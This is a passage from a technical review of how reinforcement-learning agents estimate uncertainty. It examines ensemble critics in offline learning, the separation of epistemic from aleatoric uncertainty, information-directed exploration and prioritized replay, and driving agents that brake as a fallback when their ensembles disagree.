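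A second experiment kept the number of critics at 50 but changed the disagreement among them. Adding gradient diversification raised the agent's score from 7.3 to 101.6 on medium hopper data and from 2.3 to 110.1 on expert data. The action rule stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the pattern of disagreement affects what the agent learns to do. But raising the diversification weight to five times its usual value cut the score on medium-replay data from 101.0 to 20.6.

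More disagreement is not always better, as a third experiment shows. In place of diversifying the gradients, An and colleagues directly increased the variance of the critics' estimates for recorded actions. They used expert walker2d data and the same number of critics as EDAC:

| Method | Standard deviation, recorded actions | Standard deviation, random actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5,236 |
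| Increased variance | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |

The critics of the agent with increased variance disagreed more everywhere, but the agent performed terribly. Its critics disagreed only about 1.4 times as much on random actions as on recorded ones, compared with almost 9 times for EDAC. The agent needs critics that disagree much more on random actions than on recorded ones.

None of these experiments separates uncertainty from distance, because uniformly random actions are both far from the data and hard to evaluate. A better test would compare actions that are equally far from recorded actions but have different amounts of data nearby.

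One result suggests that ensemble disagreement does not rise enough when data is scarce. The "pen-human" dataset has only 5,000 steps of people controlling a robot hand, compared with a million steps in most of the Gym datasets. An ensemble that measured lack of data should be especially cautious here, but SAC-N scored 9.5, below behaviour cloning's 25.8. EDAC scored 52.1 with its diversification weight set to 1,000, while the highest weight An and colleagues used on Gym tasks was 5. The ensemble was not cautious enough without the added diversification, although the task also differs from the Gym tasks in other ways.

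### How far the agents depart from the data

An and colleagues also measured behaviour directly. For 500,000 state-action pairs from each medium dataset, they calculated the distance between the recorded action and the one each trained agent chose in the same state. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL, including actions farther from the recorded ones.

This shows that the ensembles' success on medium data does not come from closer imitation. An and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty, which lets the agent take an action missing from the data if the critics' estimates of its value are similar. That is plausible, but a weaker penalty on distance would also let an agent move farther from the data. Lowering CQL's α should have this effect without adding any information about uncertainty. Ruling out this alternative would require showing that the agents depart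 from the data mainly by choosing actions whose value estimates are accurate.

### Two lines of code

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether it matters how disagreement passes from later states to earlier ones. They compared their method, MSG, in which each critic has its own target, with two versions in which all critics share a pessimistic target. One version subtracts standard deviations, and the other takes the lowest estimate, as SAC-N does. The code for the three versions differs by only two lines.

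On the larger AntMaze tasks, both shared-target versions failed completely, with 4 critics and with 64. MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 on "antmaze-large-play", compared with a reported 15.8 for CQL and a previous best of 39.6. It did not use the CQL-style penalty that MSG sometimes adds, so all the explicit pessimism here came from the ensemble. However, five of MSG's six best AntMaze results did use some of that penalty.

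This result is the clearest evidence among these benchmarks that an ensemble's disagreement can guide an agent through a long task, and that sharing targets can make that disagreement useless. It does not show that the disagreement is accurate. The best setting on that maze subtracted eight standard deviations from the mean. If the spread were a well-calibrated normal distribution, the true value would almost never be that low, so the multiple is better understood as a tuning setting than as a confidence level.

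The result also makes it harder to explain why SAC-N, which uses shared targets, does so well on Gym tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that sharing targets was less harmful on those tasks, at least with a small ensemble. With four critics, using the lowest estimate from critics with shared targets did as well as MSG, but no better than a single critic with the CQL-style penalty. With 64 critics, the shared-target method's performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

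The type of data probably explains part of this. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the Gym datasets as close to imitation data. An agent can do well on them by staying near recorded behaviour and improving on it a little, so the penalty only needs to be larger for unfamiliar actions at the next step. In a maze with a single reward at the end, the agent has to compare long routes, so errors in how uncertainty passes back from later steps to earlier ones matter much more.

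Tuning may explain the rest. An and colleagues used ensembles larger than 64 on hopper and smaller than 64 on halfcheetah and most of the walker2d data, so a fixed 64 may have given too little pessimism on hopper and too much on halfcheetah. SAC-N can also succeed despite the theorem about shared targets, which shows that a penalty can turn into a bonus, not that it always will.

### Cheaper ensembles

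Training 64 separate critics was about nine times slower than training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried several cheaper designs. One gives a shared network a separate output head for each member, as bootstrapped DQN does. Another, a rank-one ensemble, shares each layer's weight matrix W and gives member i two vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, that rescale it:

weights of member i = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means that each entry of W is multiplied by the matching entry of the other matrix, which has rank one because it is the product of two vectors. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, and each extra member adds only 512 numbers plus its own 256 biases.

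With four members, rank-one ensembles were the best of the low-compute designs on the Gym tasks. On AntMaze, all the low-compute designs failed with most settings, whether they had 4 or 64 members. This may be because sharing most of their weights limits how much the members can disagree, but the experiment did not measure disagreement. As on DeepSea, an uncertainty estimate can work on an easy benchmark but fail on a task that requires consistent estimates over many steps.

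### Less data, more caution?

If caution follows uncertainty, how an agent handles uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce. Chenreddy and Delage varied the amount of data in their 2026 experiments with ERSAC, their method that takes the worst case for a whole policy. For their main tests, they built their own datasets instead of using D4RL. They chose problems with a finite list of actions and collected the data using policies with different attitudes to risk. A score of 100 matches the optimal policy in RiverSwim, a small problem with a table of states, and a reference policy in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft.

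| Environment and dataset size | SAC-N | ERSAC with an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 steps per state | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 100 steps per state | 96 | 98 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 steps per state | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 steps | 93 | 101 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 |

The ellipsoid helped most with the smallest datasets. An ellipsoid that covered 90% of the sampled value functions did better than one that covered all of them, probably because it excluded a few extreme ones.

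We would expect this pattern if caution fades as knowledge grows. But the scores would also converge if more data made the task easy for any method, and RiverSwim scores cannot improve beyond 100. Both agents rely on ensembles, so the comparison is evidence that the shape of the worst case matters, but it doesn't show that either ensemble measures ignorance correctly.

Chenreddy and Delage also tested a version with an epistemic neural network on standard datasets from five Atari games. It ranked among the top three methods in every game and matched CQL on Pong and Breakout. They take the matching scores as a sign that the method's uncertainty shrinks in predictable games, but this evidence is only indirect.

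### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score might not even show that the agent learned from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They then trained ordinary offline agents on the altered data and scored them by the true reward.

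On hopper, the agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than both behaviour cloning and the policy that collected the data, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true rewards. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, although nothing in the wrong rewards encouraged this. The effect appeared with several algorithms, including CQL, and on dozens of datasets.

Li and colleagues explain it with a small grid that contains a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. A recorded run ends early if it touches lava and at a time limit if it reaches neither lava nor the key. A run that reaches the key can stay there forever.

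Suppose all the rewards are zero, and the agent plans 20 steps ahead and assumes the worst possible reward, −1, for every step after a recording ends. A run that hits lava after 3 steps is then worth −17, one that wanders until a 10-step time limit is worth −10, and one that reaches the key is worth 0. The agent therefore goes to the key, even though reaching it earns no reward. In the actual experiment, pessimistic value iteration learned the same successful policy from all three kinds of wrong reward, while behaviour cloning failed.

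Li and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent does nearly as well as the best policy even with wrong rewards. The result depends on two conditions. The first is what they call a survival instinct, in which pessimism makes the agent stay where it has data for as long as possible. The second is a positive bias in the dataset, meaning that policies that stay within the data tend to be good. This bias is common because people often stop recording after a failure or let only competent policies collect the data.

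Imitation cannot fully replace this kind of pessimism. An imitator picks recorded actions one at a time, and a recorded action can still lead to a state where the dataset has no further actions. A pessimistic agent looks further ahead and avoids those states.

In the proof, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the given reward under the constraint that it never leaves the data. The constraint assigns 1 to a state-action pair outside the data and 0 to one inside it, so it treats an action observed once the same as one observed a thousand times. An ensemble that only separated recorded actions from unrecorded ones could therefore do well on a biased dataset, even if its disagreement were otherwise unrelated to error.

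Pessimistic value iteration does use counts, so the finding is not limited to crude penalties. It also means we cannot tell from a good score on such a dataset whether an agent estimated uncertainty carefully or just followed a rule against leaving the data. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones. If an agent scored 80 with true rewards and 75 with zeros, only 5 points would come from knowing the task. None of the five algorithms they name relies on a large ensemble of critics, so it is an open question how much of their success SAC-N and MSG would keep with wrong rewards. This may be less of a problem on AntMaze, because its robots run along arbitrary paths and staying within the data does not by itself lead to the goal.

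The same mechanism can also make a pessimistic agent behave badly, even with the correct reward, if the dataset is biased against what the user wants.

### Offline learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues drop the penalty altogether, an idea they illustrate with two slot machines. The dataset contains only pulls of the first, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. An ensemble of reward models makes similar predictions for this machine, but its predictions for the second are about ten times as spread out. With a large enough penalty on this spread, the agent plays the first machine forever.

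Their agent instead trains on many possible versions of the second machine and has a memory of what has happened so far. It learns to try the second machine briefly and then keep playing whichever machine seems better. Suppose it needs ten pulls to decide and has 100 in total. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the agent earns 90 on average, and the pessimist earns 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent earns 46, only 4 less than the pessimist.

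This is an example of the possibility Murphy raised, that an agent can learn how to respond to uncertainty. But the agent needs an environment where it can experiment safely after training.

The full method, NEUBAY, extends this to robots:

1. It trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset. Each predicts the next state and the reward.
2. It picks one model at random and starts a simulation from a recorded moment.
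3. The agent acts in that model until the episode ends or the 100 models disagree about a step more than they do about any step in the dataset.
4. The actor and the critic, both of which have a memory, train on a mixture of real and simulated steps with no penalty for disagreement.

Without a penalty, something else has to prevent overestimation, and long simulations prevent much of it. The target weights the value estimate at the end of an H-step simulation by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an error in that estimate keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Simulations of 64 to 512 steps were common.

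When Ni and colleagues stopped the simulations at the 90th percentile of the model disagreement found in the data, instead of at the maximum, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Stopping earlier made the agent rely less on the models and more on its own value estimates, which were far too high.

NEUBAY scored 80.1 on those 12 datasets, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. On AntMaze it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best method of its kind. It did best with poor data, or with mediocre data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. When mediocre data covered only a narrow range, it was among the best methods on 3 of 15 datasets.

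Ni and colleagues then put a penalty on the models' disagreement back into the same agent:

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 robot datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Average over the 4 mazes with any success | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made no difference on average for the robots, and any penalty ruined performance in the mazes. But the effect varied a lot between datasets, and on medium hopper data the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. So pessimism is not always necessary for offline learning, but it helps a lot on some narrow datasets.

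NEUBAY still depends on uncertainty, because it uses disagreement among its models to determine where each simulation ends. Its ability to adapt after training seems to matter less on the robots than the slot-machine results suggest. An agent without memory, which cannot learn from earlier steps in an episode, averaged 75.8 on the 12 datasets, only 4 points lower than with memory. In the mazes, however, removing memory reduced the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

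## Measuring the estimates: do they track error and separate ignorance from noise?

An agent can score well on a benchmark even if its uncertainty estimates are wrong, so researchers also need to check the estimates themselves. An and colleagues found that critics disagree more about random actions than about recorded ones, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE's estimates with true value errors. Neither check changed how random the environment was, so neither could show whether an estimate responds to ignorance or to noise.

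### Splitting one variance into two

The members of an ensemble disagree, and a distributional critic predicts a spread of returns. An ensemble of distributional critics has both, and Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each member θ outputs N quantiles of the return, y₁(θ) to y_N(θ). They define

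epistemic = average over i of Var_θ[ yᵢ(θ) ]

aleatoric = Var_i[ average over θ of yᵢ(θ) ]

The epistemic part is the members' disagreement about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance of the single distribution formed by averaging the members' quantiles. The two parts always add up to the variance of all the outputs pooled.

Here are two cases with two members and two quantiles each:

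| Member 1 | Member 2 | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 4, 14 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

In the first case, the members disagree by 4 about each quantile, which gives a variance of 4. Their averaged distribution has outcomes of 2 and 12, with a variance of 25. This split is sensible because the members agree that the two outcomes are 10 apart and disagree only about where the pair lies.

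In the second case, one member predicts a guaranteed return of 5 and the other predicts either 0 or 10. Both predictions have a mean of 5, so the Q-values are identical, but the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 6.25 because it counts disagreement about noise as ignorance about value. An exploration bonus based on this estimate would draw the agent to an action whose average return is not in dispute. The estimate is more useful for a risk-averse agent, since the predictions do disagree about whether the action is safe.

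An alternative formula takes the variance of the members' means as epistemic uncertainty and the average of their individual variances as aleatoric. The totals stay the same, and the first case still splits into 4 and 25, but the second now splits into 0 and 12.5. The alternative can fail for untrained networks, though it seems better in the second case. Suppose two untrained networks output (0, 10) and (10, 0). With no data, all the uncertainty should be epistemic. The formula of Clements and colleagues gives 25 epistemic and 0 aleatoric, and the alternative gives the reverse. Neither formula is right in every case, and the better choice depends on whether the agent needs information about the mean or about the whole distribution.

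To save computation, Clements and colleagues train only two networks, A and B, for the uncertainty estimates:

epistemic ≈ ½ · average over i of (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²

aleatoric ≈ covariance of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B) across the quantiles

These formulas treat the two networks as a sample from a larger population. They are correct on average over many such pairs but can be far off for a single pair. They give 8 and 25 in the first case, and 12.5 and 0 in the second, where all the spread counts as ignorance. Using more quantiles reduces the error, but the proof assumes that a network's outputs are uncorrelated. In a small regression problem, a network with 10 units per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 units per layer, the estimates were close to those of a 20-network ensemble.

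### What a clean test would need

To find out whether an estimate separates the two kinds of uncertainty, a researcher should change one and hold the other fixed. Giving the agent the same number of observations of a quiet action and a noisy one does not do this, because noise makes an average harder to learn. In this table, the uncertainty is the noise divided by the square root of the number of pulls:

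| Slot machine | Noise in payouts | Pulls | Uncertainty about the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Noisy, same number of pulls | 5 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Noisy, same ignorance | 5 | 625 | 0.2 |

A good epistemic estimate should be the same for the first and third machines, and a good aleatoric estimate should be five times as large for the third as for the first. The second machine shows why it may be correct for an ensemble's members to disagree more about a noisy action.

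### A windy cliff and five small games

Clements and colleagues built UA-DQN, an agent that subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's estimated mean return, then adds random noise scaled to the epistemic estimate. They tested it in a two-by-five grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. One path runs along a ledge, where wind blows the agent off with probability 5%. That path has an expected return of 4.8, while the safe path always returns 4.

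With λ = 0.5 the agent learned to take the safe path, and with λ = 0 it took the ledge. The researchers also compared two noise estimates in the risk-averse agent, the covariance above and the plain variance of the learned quantiles. The plain variance is too large early on because it includes some ignorance, and the agent using it took longer to find the safe path and fell more often. The agents differed only in how they chose actions, and there were 30 seeds, so this is good evidence that the noise estimate affects behaviour and that a better one can help. The wind stayed at 5% throughout, so the experiment did not vary noise while holding ignorance fixed.

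The other test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 10 seeds. UA-DQN did significantly better than QR-DQN, which did better than DQN and bootstrapped DQN. For these games the researchers set λ to zero, so the agent did not use its aleatoric estimate, and the result cannot show that separating the two uncertainties helped.

UA-DQN's results are weak evidence even about its epistemic estimate. At the end of training, 10–20% of its actions were still not the ones with the highest mean value. QR-DQN gets worse when it takes more random actions, so Clements and colleagues infer that UA-DQN chose well when to explore. But adding noise to values mostly swaps actions whose values are nearly equal, which does little harm, whereas QR-DQN's random actions can be much worse than the best one. Noise of a constant size would have the same advantage, and they did not test it. The estimate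 also covers only the error in fitting the current temporal-difference target, as they acknowledge, so it does not pass uncertainty back from later states, as deep exploration requires.

### Exploration that discounts noisy actions

If two actions look equally promising and the agent is equally unsure about both, it should usually try the less noisy one, because each observation is more informative. Neither an upper confidence bound nor Thompson sampling takes this into account. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that does, called information-directed sampling. The agent takes the action with the lowest value of

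(estimated regret)² / information gain

The estimated regret of an action is the highest upper confidence bound of any action minus this action's lower confidence bound. The information gain is

log(1 + σ²/ρ²)

where σ² is the variance across the heads of a bootstrapped DQN and ρ² is the variance of the return predicted by a separate C51 head. The agent divides ρ² by its average over the actions, so that only relative noise matters.

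Suppose two actions both have a mean of 5 and σ = 1, but ρ² is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. With bounds of 0.1 standard deviations, the value used on Atari, the estimated regret of each is 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2. The information gain is 1.10 for the less noisy action and 0.51 for the noisier one, so the ratios of squared regret to information gain are 0.036 and 0.078. The agent picks the lower ratio and so takes the less noisy action, and it would do so even if that action's mean were as low as 4.91.

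Nikolov and colleagues tested the rule on 55 Atari games, with scores as a percentage of human performance:

| Agent | How it explores | Noise estimate | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | One head per episode | None | 553% | 139% |
| DQN-IDS | Information-directed | Constant | 757% | 187% |
| C51-IDS | Information-directed | Learned | 1,058% | 253% |

The comparison between the last two agents is fairly well controlled. Training the C51 head did not alter the layers it shared with the other heads, and both agents acted on the heads' average when evaluated. The learned noise estimate could therefore improve the score only by changing what data the agent collected. This is some of the better evidence that a second uncertainty signal changes learning. However, each agent had just three seeds, and only C51-IDS set a floor on ρ². The floor was meant to keep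 the agent from fixating on actions that seemed to have no noise, and removing it changed the agent's mean score by 23 percentage points. The first and second agents also used different optimisers.

The experiment does not show that ρ² measured noise, because the games' randomness did not vary. Clements and colleagues object that ρ² partly measures ignorance, because a distributional critic's spread is unreliable in unfamiliar states. If the spread is too wide there, the information gain comes out too small and the agent explores those states less. A control that shuffled ρ² among the actions would show whether it mattered which action got which value.

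Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, criticise a different combination, a bonus equal to a weighted sum of the two uncertainties, because the aleatoric part never shrinks and so the agent keeps taking risks. Their agent learns a return distribution that also reflects uncertainty about its own parameters, and picks the action with the highest mean minus variance. On two Atari games and a driving simulator, it beat agents that used epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or the sum of the two. But it subtracts a single variance that combines both uncertainties, so its success gives little support for separating them.

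### Four estimators in the same agent

Charpentier and colleagues gave DQN four kinds of uncertainty estimate and compared them on three small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander) with five seeds. Two were dropout and a plain ensemble. The third, deep kernel learning, puts a Gaussian process on top of a network, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, but it does not separate the two kinds. The fourth, an evidential network, estimates how much training data resembles the current state and combines its prediction with a fixed prior accordingly:

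estimate = (n₀ · prior + n · prediction) / (n₀ + n)

Here n is the estimated amount of similar data and n₀ is the weight of the prior. With n₀ = 1, a prior mean of 0 and a prediction of 8, the estimate is 7.2 when n is 9 and 0 when n is 0.

The methods did very differently on the two direct checks of epistemic uncertainty:

| Check | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | Evidential network |
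|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flags states made of pure noise | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Well |

The first row may be a little unfair, because an agent's returns grow as it improves, and a 10% disagreement about a value of 100 is ten times as large as a 10% disagreement about a value of 10. A better policy also reaches new states. Still, an agent cannot use a rising estimate to tell when it has learned enough. The second row is probably more serious for ensembles, although the ensemble tested lacked the random prior functions that keep members' predictions apart where there are no data. The states in that check were random numbers unrelated to the task, so an estimate could pass by measuring only familiarity, even if it did not track errors in value.

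Charpentier and colleagues also ran their proposed comparison of epistemic and aleatoric sampling. All three methods that provide both estimates learned significantly faster with epistemic sampling. In another experiment, they trained the networks with the same ε-greedy exploration, then changed only the sampling rule and added disturbances to the states, actions or transitions. Epistemic sampling again earned more reward.

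Because the networks were trained in the same way, the difference in reward must come from the sampling. But it could come from the size of the uncertainty estimates rather than the kind of uncertainty they measure. Suppose two actions have means of 10 and 9. If an agent adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each, it picks the worse action 44% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does so only 8% of the time. If the epistemic estimates were smaller, sampling with them would therefore yield more reward even if they contained no information. Scaling both sets of estimates to the same average size would remove the problem.

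These tests also varied ignorance and noise together. Stronger disturbances make an environment more random, but they also take the agent into states it has not seen. A higher epistemic estimate could therefore be a correct response to the unfamiliar states or a mistaken response to the noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network gave consistently higher estimates when the states were disturbed. Disturbed actions were the hardest case for all the methods.

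### Choosing what to learn from

An uncertainty estimate can also determine which stored experiences an agent trains on. The usual method, prioritized experience replay, favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors. A noisy transition keeps producing large errors after the agent has learned its average, so the agent keeps training on it for no benefit. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* replaces the error with

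priority = ½ · log(1 + (δ² + E)/A)

where E and A are the epistemic and aleatoric estimates of Clements and colleagues, and δ is the gap between the ensemble's mean and the target. The δ² term covers a failure of pure disagreement: if all the members start at the same wrong value, E is zero although they have everything to learn.

The paper calls δ² + E the target epistemic uncertainty, but it includes noise. If the agent knows for certain that an action returns 0 or 10 with equal chance, E is 0, but every target is 5 away from the mean, so δ² is 25. Dividing by A, which is also 25, gives a ratio of 1 and a priority of 0.35. For an action that returns 4 or 6 with equal chance, δ² and A are both 1, so the priority is again 0.35. Dividing by A therefore stops the agent from favouring noisy transitions, which may be why using δ² + E alone did not work well in practice.

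Of the experiments described here, the paper's slot-machine test comes closest to varying noise while holding ignorance fixed. Five machines had the same average payout of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1, and the agent's initial estimates were equally far from the truth for each. Ordinary prioritisation trained too often on the noisiest machine. The new priority reduced the error faster, and did nearly as well as one based on the true distance between each estimate and the correct average. It also beat a priority based on how often the agent had trained on each machine, which doesn't account for the average of a noisier machine taking longer to learn. Ignorance was equal only at the start, because the priorities soon gave the machines different amounts of training.

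The result was similar over 300 seeds in a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end. The agent trained too much on the random rewards under ordinary prioritisation, but concentrated on the later steps under the new method.

On 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game, the researchers compared two agents that had identical ensembles of ten distributional heads. One used the new priority and the other used the temporal-difference error. The agent with the new priority had the higher median score. This comparison isolates the effect of the signal better than most Atari results do, but the effect is on training, since the estimate does not choose the agent's actions. The experiment also did not vary the noise in the games.

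The paper also compares an ensemble's disagreement with the exact Bayesian answer. Fifty quantile regressors learned the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, starting from the same prior as the Bayesian calculation. The exact posterior variance is 1/(n + 1) after n observations, or 0.1 after nine. The variance across the ensemble also fell toward zero, but at the wrong rate, which depended partly on the learning rate. The noise estimate was slightly too low because the quantiles missed rare outcomes.

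### How noise and ignorance get mixed up

The way networks learn can make noise look like permanent ignorance. Suppose each ensemble member sees its own random draws and moves its estimate a tenth of the way to every new payout. However long training lasts, each member's estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 1.15 if the payouts have a standard deviation of 5, and about 0.23 if they have a standard deviation of 1. Even after a million pulls of each machine, the members therefore disagree five times as much about the noisier one. Smaller steps reduce the disagreement but make the agent learn more slowly.

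Different starting weights keep ensemble members' estimates apart for a while even without noise. If two estimates begin 10 apart and each moves a tenth of the way to a target that is always 5 at every update, they are still about 3.5 apart after ten updates, even though one observation would have been enough to determine the target. This gap reflects unfinished optimisation, and more training on the same data would remove it.

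Ignorance can also look like noise. Nikolov and colleagues point out that targets vary even in a deterministic environment, because they depend on a policy that is still changing. For example, if an action always gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the estimated value of the next state rises from 5 to 9 as the policy improves, the target rises from 5.5 to 9.1. A distributional critic trained equally often on these two targets learns a standard deviation of 1.8, even though the environment is deterministic.

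A change in the environment can have the same effect. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) sets an agent's learning rate to epistemic/(epistemic + aleatoric), so that it learns quickly when it is ignorant and slowly when its data are noisy. In the slot-machine experiments, the agent estimates the noise from the squared prediction error. If a machine's average payout jumps from 5 to 9 while its noise stays at 1, the squared errors at first average 17 instead of 1. The noise estimate then starts to rise. Unless the members' disagreement rises faster, this lowers the learning rate just when it should go up. Lee and colleagues report a benefit over two standard methods when payouts change, but the results varied a lot between runs.

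### Is there a correct split to find?

*Position* argues that popular definitions of the two uncertainties contradict each other even in simple problems. Suppose an agent has concluded that a slot machine either always pays or never pays. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data there is. The first definition is the most useful for exploration here, because a single pull would settle the question.

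The paper also cites measurements on image classifiers in which estimates of ignorance and noise had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and the noise estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ignorance estimates did. This is a bad sign for methods that borrow these formulas, though the result may not carry over to value functions. The high correlation also doesn't prove that the estimates failed, because unfamiliar images could be more ambiguous. An experiment with matched machines, like the one in the table above, would rule out this explanation by making ignorance and noise vary independently.

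Uncertainty described as "irreducible" may also be irreducible only for a particular model or set of inputs. A coin flip counts as random, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unambiguous only within a particular model. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can turn apparent noise into something learnable. If a robot's wheels slip only on wet floors and it can't detect water, the slipping looks random. With a moisture sensor, the robot could learn to predict it. This makes it hard to define a single correct split between the two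 kinds of uncertainty, but it is less of a problem for a particular agent, whose designer has already fixed its sensors and network.

An action rule may not need the split at all. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes to ask how much a given amount of new data would be expected to reduce uncertainty:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after m more observations

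Suppose an agent's belief about an action's average return has a variance of 4. Unlimited data would reduce that variance by 4, to zero, however noisy the action is. One more observation would reduce it by 3.2 if the noise has a variance of 1, but by only 0.55 if the noise has a variance of 25. To learn quickly, an agent therefore still needs to account for noise, which is the idea behind information-directed sampling.

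The measure of uncertainty should also depend on the decision. Suppose one action is known to return 6 on average, and another's average return is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Learning which it is would let the agent get 7 on average instead of 6. If the possibilities were 1 and 5, the variance would be the same, but the information would not help, because the agent would choose the first action either way.

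The difficulty is that the agent has to predict its own future data, using a model that may be poor because it has seen little data. In simple problems with exact calculations, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty could be far from the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. The measure was closer to the information that one more observation would give about the model, and using it to select training data still worked better than using total uncertainty. An estimate that would fail the test with matched machines might therefore still be good enough for choosing what to try next, but relying on it to decide whether the agent knows enough to act would be much riskier.

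## Agents that stop, fall back or ask for help when uncertain

Some agents brake, refuse a task or ask someone what to do when their uncertainty is high. This makes the effect of the uncertainty estimate easier to measure, because a researcher can run the same trained network with and without the rule that triggers these actions and compare the results.

### A threshold on disagreement

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, use a simple rule for a trained ensemble. For each action, the agent calculates

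ratio = standard deviation across members / mean across members

The agent rules out every action whose ratio is above a limit and takes the action with the highest mean among the rest. If no action is left, it takes a fallback action that the designer chose in advance.

Suppose the limit on the ratio of standard deviation to mean value is 0.1. Overtaking has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so its ratio is 0.2. Staying in the lane has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.05. The agent therefore stays in its lane, although overtaking has the higher mean.

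To set the limit, the designers run the trained agent in familiar situations, record the ratios of the actions it chooses, and put the limit a little above them. This keeps false alarms rare in those situations, but it doesn't show how many dangers the alarm will miss in unfamiliar ones.

The best uncertainty limit for stopping depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. But a standard deviation across networks is not a probability of collision, so the designer has to try several limits and count the needless stops and collisions under each. Even a low false alarm rate can affect many trips. If 1% of decisions raise a false alarm and a trip has 80 decisions, 55% of trips would include at least one, assuming the alarms are independent. In practice, false alarms tend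 to cluster, so they would affect fewer trips.

### Braking for unfamiliar traffic

Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks with randomized priors to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway, among cars with target speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. In familiar traffic, the ratio for the chosen action settled at about 0.01, so they set the limit at 0.02. The fallback was to stay in the lane and brake hard.

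They then tested situations missing from training. In one, a car stood still 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The ensemble's mean value was highest for keeping the same speed, which would have caused a collision. But the ratios rose above the limit as soon as the stopped car came within sensor range, and the truck braked in time. An ordinary DQN agent braked too late.

In another test, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. Changing lanes had the highest mean value but a ratio above 0.025, while braking gently had a ratio of about 0.015. The truck therefore braked gently, let the car pass and then overtook. The DQN agent changed lanes and caused a collision.

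The limit clearly changed what the truck did in both cases, but these are single scenarios rather than collision rates. A much simpler alarm might also have worked, because neither speed occurred in training. A program that checked for unfamiliar speeds would have flagged both cars without an ensemble.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same rule to a car crossing an intersection. They set the limit at 0.2; in familiar traffic, 99% of the ratios were below 0.15. The trained agent occasionally collided in the 100 test episodes with familiar traffic, and the limit prevented all of these collisions. When the other cars drove faster than in training, at up to 20 metres per second, the limit prevented most collisions. The agent used its fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster.

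The collisions under familiar conditions happened in situations that were possible but rare in training. Hoel and colleagues explain that the networks had too little training on these situations to learn to cancel their random priors there.

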